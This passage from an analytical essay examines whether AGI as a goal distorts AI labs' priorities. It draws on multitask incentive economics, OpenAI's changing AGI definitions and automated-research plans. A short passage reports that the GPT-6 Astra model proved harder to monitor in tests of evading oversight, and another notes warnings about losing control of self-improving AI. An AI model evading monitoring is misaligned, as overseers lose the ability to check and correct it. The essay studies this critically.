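- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a judgement about what is desirable as a purely technical matter. To call someone intelligent, as to call someone healthy, is partly to judge which abilities are good to have. Mathematical definitions of "universal intelligence" leave that judgement unexamined.
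- **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives select a goal that has little merit of its own. Researchers compete for the top score on popular benchmarks because it brings prestige and money, even where the score says little about how a model will perform in real use. Fashion can also sideline a good idea. The field neglected deep learning for decades while companies bet on expert systems, an older approach to AI.
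- **Generality debt.** Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut today means more work later. In the same way, developers can use a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge under the loads it will carry, but nobody can test a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" under normal operating conditions.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Most people have no part in choosing the goals. The press often repeats claims that AI can replace experts in a profession without asking the experts, and even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies.

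Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend three remedies. Researchers should state specific goals, such as translating medical leaflets into Luo with fewer than a set number of errors. The field should pursue many goals through many approaches and spread its computing power more evenly among them. More people should help set the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, people affected by the results and the workers who label data.

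The examples make each trap believable, but they do not show how much the goal of AGI adds to it. Researchers also chased benchmark scores in image recognition, where AGI was not the goal. Isolating the effect of that goal would require comparing groups that pursue AGI with similar groups that do not, and this position paper includes no such comparison.

The paper also accepts that an emergency such as the climate crisis may require a common goal, and suggests that AI researchers who want one should aim to support and benefit human beings. That suggestion runs into the first trap, since "benefit" is at least as vague as "AGI" and people who agree on the word may want opposite things. OpenAI's mission already combines the two terms. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to settle such disagreements through democratic debate, so their proposal is closer to a procedure than to a goal.

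### A field and a company

These arguments are about a research field, which no one directs. A field benefits from trying many approaches while nobody knows which will succeed, as the long neglect of deep learning suggests. A company can reasonably specialise, and the field could still have many goals if companies chose different ones.

A company's single goal narrows the whole field only if other companies share it and together they hold most of the resources. Suppose a field has 100 units of computing power. If 20 laboratories hold five units each and four pursue AGI, 80 units remain for other goals. If three companies hold 90 units and all pursue AGI, only ten remain, even if every university works on something different. Frontier AI is closer to the second case. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train leading models has doubled every few months, which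 gives companies an advantage in setting goals for everyone.

The complaint against a company has to be that a single goal leads people to neglect work the company itself needs or has promised, such as the long-term safety research to which OpenAI pledged a share of its chips in 2023.

### How effort leaves the work nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives a well-known economic explanation for this kind of neglect, using teachers as an example. Teachers paid according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills may work harder, but they may also stop teaching what the tests leave out, such as curiosity or clear writing.

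In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. For a fixed wage, the worker is willing to put in a certain number of hours and does not mind which tasks those hours go to, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. A bonus for a measured task gives the worker a reason to shift hours to it from the others.

Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory can divide a 40-hour week between raising a model's benchmark scores and looking for hidden faults. Her manager can measure only the first. The laboratory needs both, so let the value of her week be the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other.

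- On a fixed salary, she follows her manager's request and spends 20 hours on each. The value is 20 × 20 = 400.
- With a bonus for higher scores, she works 50 hours and spends all of them on scores. The value is 50 × 0 = 0.

The laboratory gets ten more hours of work but none of what it wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when tasks compete for a worker's effort in this way and the unmeasured task is essential, it is best to pay no bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk.

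Real jobs are rarely so extreme, and the model also covers cases where an hour on one task displaces only part of an hour on the other. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, the formula is fairly simple:

Best bonus per hour = value of an hour on the measured task − (hours of unmeasured work displaced × value of an hour of unmeasured work)

Let another hour on scores be worth $100 to the laboratory and another hour of looking for faults $150.

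| Effect of one more hour on benchmark scores | Calculation | Best bonus per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Displaces a full hour of looking for faults | 100 − 150 | −$50 |
| Displaces half an hour | 100 − 75 | $25 |
| Displaces nothing | 100 − 0 | $100 |
| Leads to an extra half-hour of looking for faults | 100 + 75 | $175 |

A negative bonus means the employer should discourage work on scores, or at least pay nothing extra for it. In the bottom row, work on each task makes the other easier, perhaps because an engineer who studies why a model fails a benchmark also discovers its faults. Whether rewards for capability take resources from safety research therefore depends on how much the two compete for the same people and chips, and they compete directly when every chip is in use.

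Nobody can measure progress towards AGI directly, so a company that wants to reward progress has to use substitutes such as benchmark scores, revenue or launch dates. The distortion of priorities comes from those rewards rather than from having a single goal. A company with six goals would have the same problem if it could measure only one of them, while a company with one vague goal and flat salaries might have very little distortion.

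As one remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers divide jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another, on a fixed wage, does the rest. This is an argument for a separate long-term safety team whose budget does not depend on quarterly results.

Employees who own shares have a stake in the company's future. In the fast-food chains Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus. Franchisees can be trusted with such strong rewards because they also own the restaurant's future value and would lose by damaging it to raise one month's sales. Shares similarly give an engineer a reason to protect the company's reputation, but the share price reflects harm to outsiders only if the company expects to pay for it.

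### What OpenAI has meant by AGI

The meaning of AGI became commercially important in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Under their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019 to its disappearance.

The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract worth billions, because it didn't specify how much work counts as "most" or who should measure it. In December 2024, journalists reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a stricter test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test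 as an addition to wording much like the charter's, so a system would have had to meet both definitions.

OpenAI could meet the definition of AGI in its mission without meeting the one in its contract. This would happen if it built a system that did most paid work better than people, but rivals with similar systems forced prices down so far that the system could never earn $100 billion.

| Period | Test for AGI | Who judged | What followed from AGI |
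|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, from 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not specified | OpenAI's mission is to make it benefit everyone |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Also able to earn early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights would end |
| From October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Some of Microsoft's rights would end |
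| From April 2026 | None in the contract | Nobody | No effect on payments |

Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). A new panel was then supposed to provide an independent check, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no published criteria, no list of members and no standards for the panel to apply. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement before any panel had confirmed AGI. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

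Four months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) nevertheless connected the launch with the charter's definition, so readers could easily think that OpenAI had met a fixed standard.

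OpenAI used "AGI" to mean several different things within a few years, which is strong evidence for the illusion of consensus but weaker evidence of distorted priorities. The profit test determined when a licence would end, and there is no sign that researchers chose projects to pass it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the economic definition helps guide OpenAI's engineering decisions, but they do not name a decision that it changed.

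### Automated research as a goal

OpenAI now also has a narrower goal than AGI, which is to automate research. The Information reported that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. By the following spring, the company was calling a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). The project combined OpenAI's work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In *Research acceleration*, Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

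In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built the intern and was making strong progress towards the 2028 target, as Fortune (2026) reported. A goal with a date and a description is easier to check than AGI, so it partly meets the first of the three remedies. But OpenAI could still adjust it. In Heaven's account, the intern was supposed to handle tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI declared success, it defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", without specifying a length of time. OpenAI also judged the result by its own metrics.

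One of OpenAI's published figures could mislead if managers rewarded it. In mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures how much work AI agents do rather than what they discover. If teams earned credit for raising it, they could double it by giving agents unnecessary experiments, and people would have less time to check the results. OpenAI has not said that it rewards teams this way.

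Astra's training partly fits the worry about neglected work. Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training was supervised in significant part by other models, and it proved harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. We would expect this if capability attracts effort more easily than monitoring does. But people who cared only about the goal would not have done everything OpenAI did. It measured the decline in monitorability, called it serious and made improvement a research priority, and it had earlier delayed the release to add safety tests.

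Anthropic's official purpose refers to "advanced AI", not AGI, but automated research is still central to its plans. Mowshowitz read the company's S-1 filing closely and concluded that its core business plan is "closing the loop", and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI development could become a closed loop. At first, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots wrote short pieces for people to copy, and later coding agents began to edit whole files. Today's agents run code and delegate hours of work to one another. The loop would close when agents could build and train the next models themselves. Anthropic warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

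Two companies with different official purposes have therefore arrived at much the same project. That counts against the view that AGI, as a word or a goal, causes the distortion. Competition and money explain the similarity better. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A company with commitments that large would need very capable products even without the concept of AGI.

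The goal may also be partly a sales pitch. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the large companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Hype can still affect priorities, because a company that has promised investors an automated researcher will be embarrassed to use its chips for something else.

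### Where the chips and the people went

Budgets are better evidence of a company's priorities than slogans. In August 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had given up good products, including the video generator Sora and the web browser Atlas, to concentrate its scarce chips and staff on general-purpose AI for office work, scientific discovery and the infrastructure behind them (Huxiu, *Sam Altman最新访谈*, 2026).

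OpenAI took on those consumer apps and media products to put its chips to use if revenue fell short, not to pursue a healthy variety of goals. Altman said in another interview that the company had ordered enormous amounts of computing power and worried in early 2025 that revenue would not keep up. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman blamed himself for spreading the company too thin. OpenAI narrowed its focus once it was confident that better models would pay for themselves.

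Resources did move towards the main goal, but that distorted priorities only if the abandoned work was worth more than what replaced it, and few people would argue that for a video app. OpenAI's long-term safety team is a stronger case, because it failed to get computing power even though the company had publicly said the team's problem was vital. But the team's former leader complained about products, which suggests that commercial pressure did at least as much harm as the pursuit of AGI.

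Counting a company's papers would only partly show whether a single goal distorts its priorities. A company that publishes less safety research may be doing less of it, or may be keeping useful results from competitors. Staff numbers are ambiguous too. When OpenAI closes a safety team and moves its members elsewhere, they may continue the same work under another manager or start improving products. To test the claim properly, we would need data on how each company divided its computing power and staff among research topics over several years, including the years before it adopted the goal. Companies treat much of this as a commercial secret.

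### The case for a common goal

Altman's account of a difficult year also supports the case for a single goal. Several thousand people cannot ask the chief executive about every choice. A common goal helps an engineer on one team guess what another team will need, and gives both teams a reason to drop an unproductive project. With ten equally important goals, a manager can defend almost any project by choosing the goal that suits it, and settling priorities takes more meetings.

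A mission can also restrain the pursuit of profit. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would mean "changing our focus", so it would license its early technology instead. The clause ending Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI had a similar purpose, since it would have kept the most powerful systems from an investor's control.

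Neither restraint lasted. A mission limits profit-seeking only while someone is both able and willing to enforce it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 and now sells products to very many customers. Under the reported profit test, Microsoft would have lost its rights only when OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay the early investors everything they were due. By then, the restriction would have cost those investors much less.

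Another response is to keep the goal but define it better. *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other grades performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median, an "expert" one reaches the top tenth, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. People could then describe a model as expert at programming but below competent at planning a building project, without having to agree on whether it is AGI.

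Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as the best alternative to their own view. They accept that it separates disagreements about goals, predictions and risks that other definitions mix up. They also compare it to the official levels for self-driving cars, which people could use to set standards for particular risks. They admit they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids their traps.

The strongest evidence for general systems came after their paper. Astra can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and build a 3D city scene. It helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers and set records on tests in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, according to Fried. AI systems solved much harder mathematical problems that autumn. One training run can therefore serve dozens of specific goals, including many that its developers never chose. A mathematician who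 wanted a specialised theorem-prover in 2023 may be better off with a system built to be general.

These gains seriously weaken the claim that a general goal crowds out specific ones. They do less to answer the economic argument. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check and scientific benchmarks come with answers, so we would expect both kinds of work to flourish when companies reward measurable results. The gains are little evidence about work that is hard to score, such as finding out whether a model is hiding something.

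There are three replies to the case for making AGI a goal. First, people usually want that goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having several specific ones. Second, the term has so much cultural weight that defining it carefully will not stop others from using it to demand money and power. Third, researchers who focus on building a technology can forget the people it is for.

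The point about cultural weight has held up best. A better definition does not help if the companies making announcements can ignore it. Google DeepMind's levels had been available for nearly three years when Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while admitting that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how a technical term has moved away from its earlier meaning.

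The argument that pursuing AGI conflicts with pluralism is less convincing now that one system can do so many jobs. The remaining concern is mainly about concentration, since a few companies decide which jobs receive attention, and languages or diseases that would bring in little revenue may still come last. A company can lose sight of people whether it is pursuing AGI or just revenue.

The remaining claim is that a vague goal weakens accountability. Executives who pursue one can decide afterwards what counts as progress, and nobody can hold them to a standard they are free to change. This is a real fault in how AI companies set priorities, but a much narrower one than the charge that the goal of AGI distorts everything they do.

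### Would a vote correct it?

Companies have good reason to hire people who believe in their goal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker who wants exactly what the employer wants needs no bonus and gives unmeasured tasks their proper share of attention. A laboratory whose staff share its goal can pay flat salaries and avoid much of the distortion that bonuses cause.

The same hiring makes staff a poor check on the goal. Someone who thinks AGI is a bad idea is less likely to apply to OpenAI, and more likely to leave. Large groups usually correct individual mistakes, but only if their members make different ones. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly, and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If all 101 rely on the same assumption, they will be right or wrong together, so the majority will do no better than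 a single person.

People who want to build AGI can still disagree about how to pursue it. The Anthropic staff who publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning still thought advanced AI was important, and many people join such companies because they think AI is dangerous. Suppose 900 of a laboratory's 1,000 staff want to build AGI and 100 do not. A proposal to abandon AGI would fail badly, but a proposal to move a tenth of the chips from training to the search for hidden faults could pass with the votes of the 100 sceptics and 401 of the other 900.

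Ferreras's argument about staff knowledge also applies here, because staff see work that managers cannot measure. If staff representatives had a say over research budgets and bonus criteria, they could protect such work better than a distant board, though they might be tempted not to because they own shares themselves.

Questioning the goal itself requires people who did not join because of it. The recommendation to include users, people from other disciplines and data workers therefore matters most here, though they need not each have an equal vote. It also matters whether they are included before the goal is set. BigScience's volunteers joined after the founders had set the main goal, and a company that invites outsiders to discuss how its automated researcher should behave has already decided to build one.

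A company could also give outsiders power over definitions, which would be a smaller change than giving them a vote on every project. The OpenAI Foundation must approve any change to the company's mission, but that protects little if executives alone can decide what the mission's central term means. A panel that included staff, users and data workers could have the right to approve the definition and the tests. For the March 2028 target, the panel could settle in advance how long a task the automated researcher must complete, how people will check its findings, and how much computing power to reserve for research outside the target.
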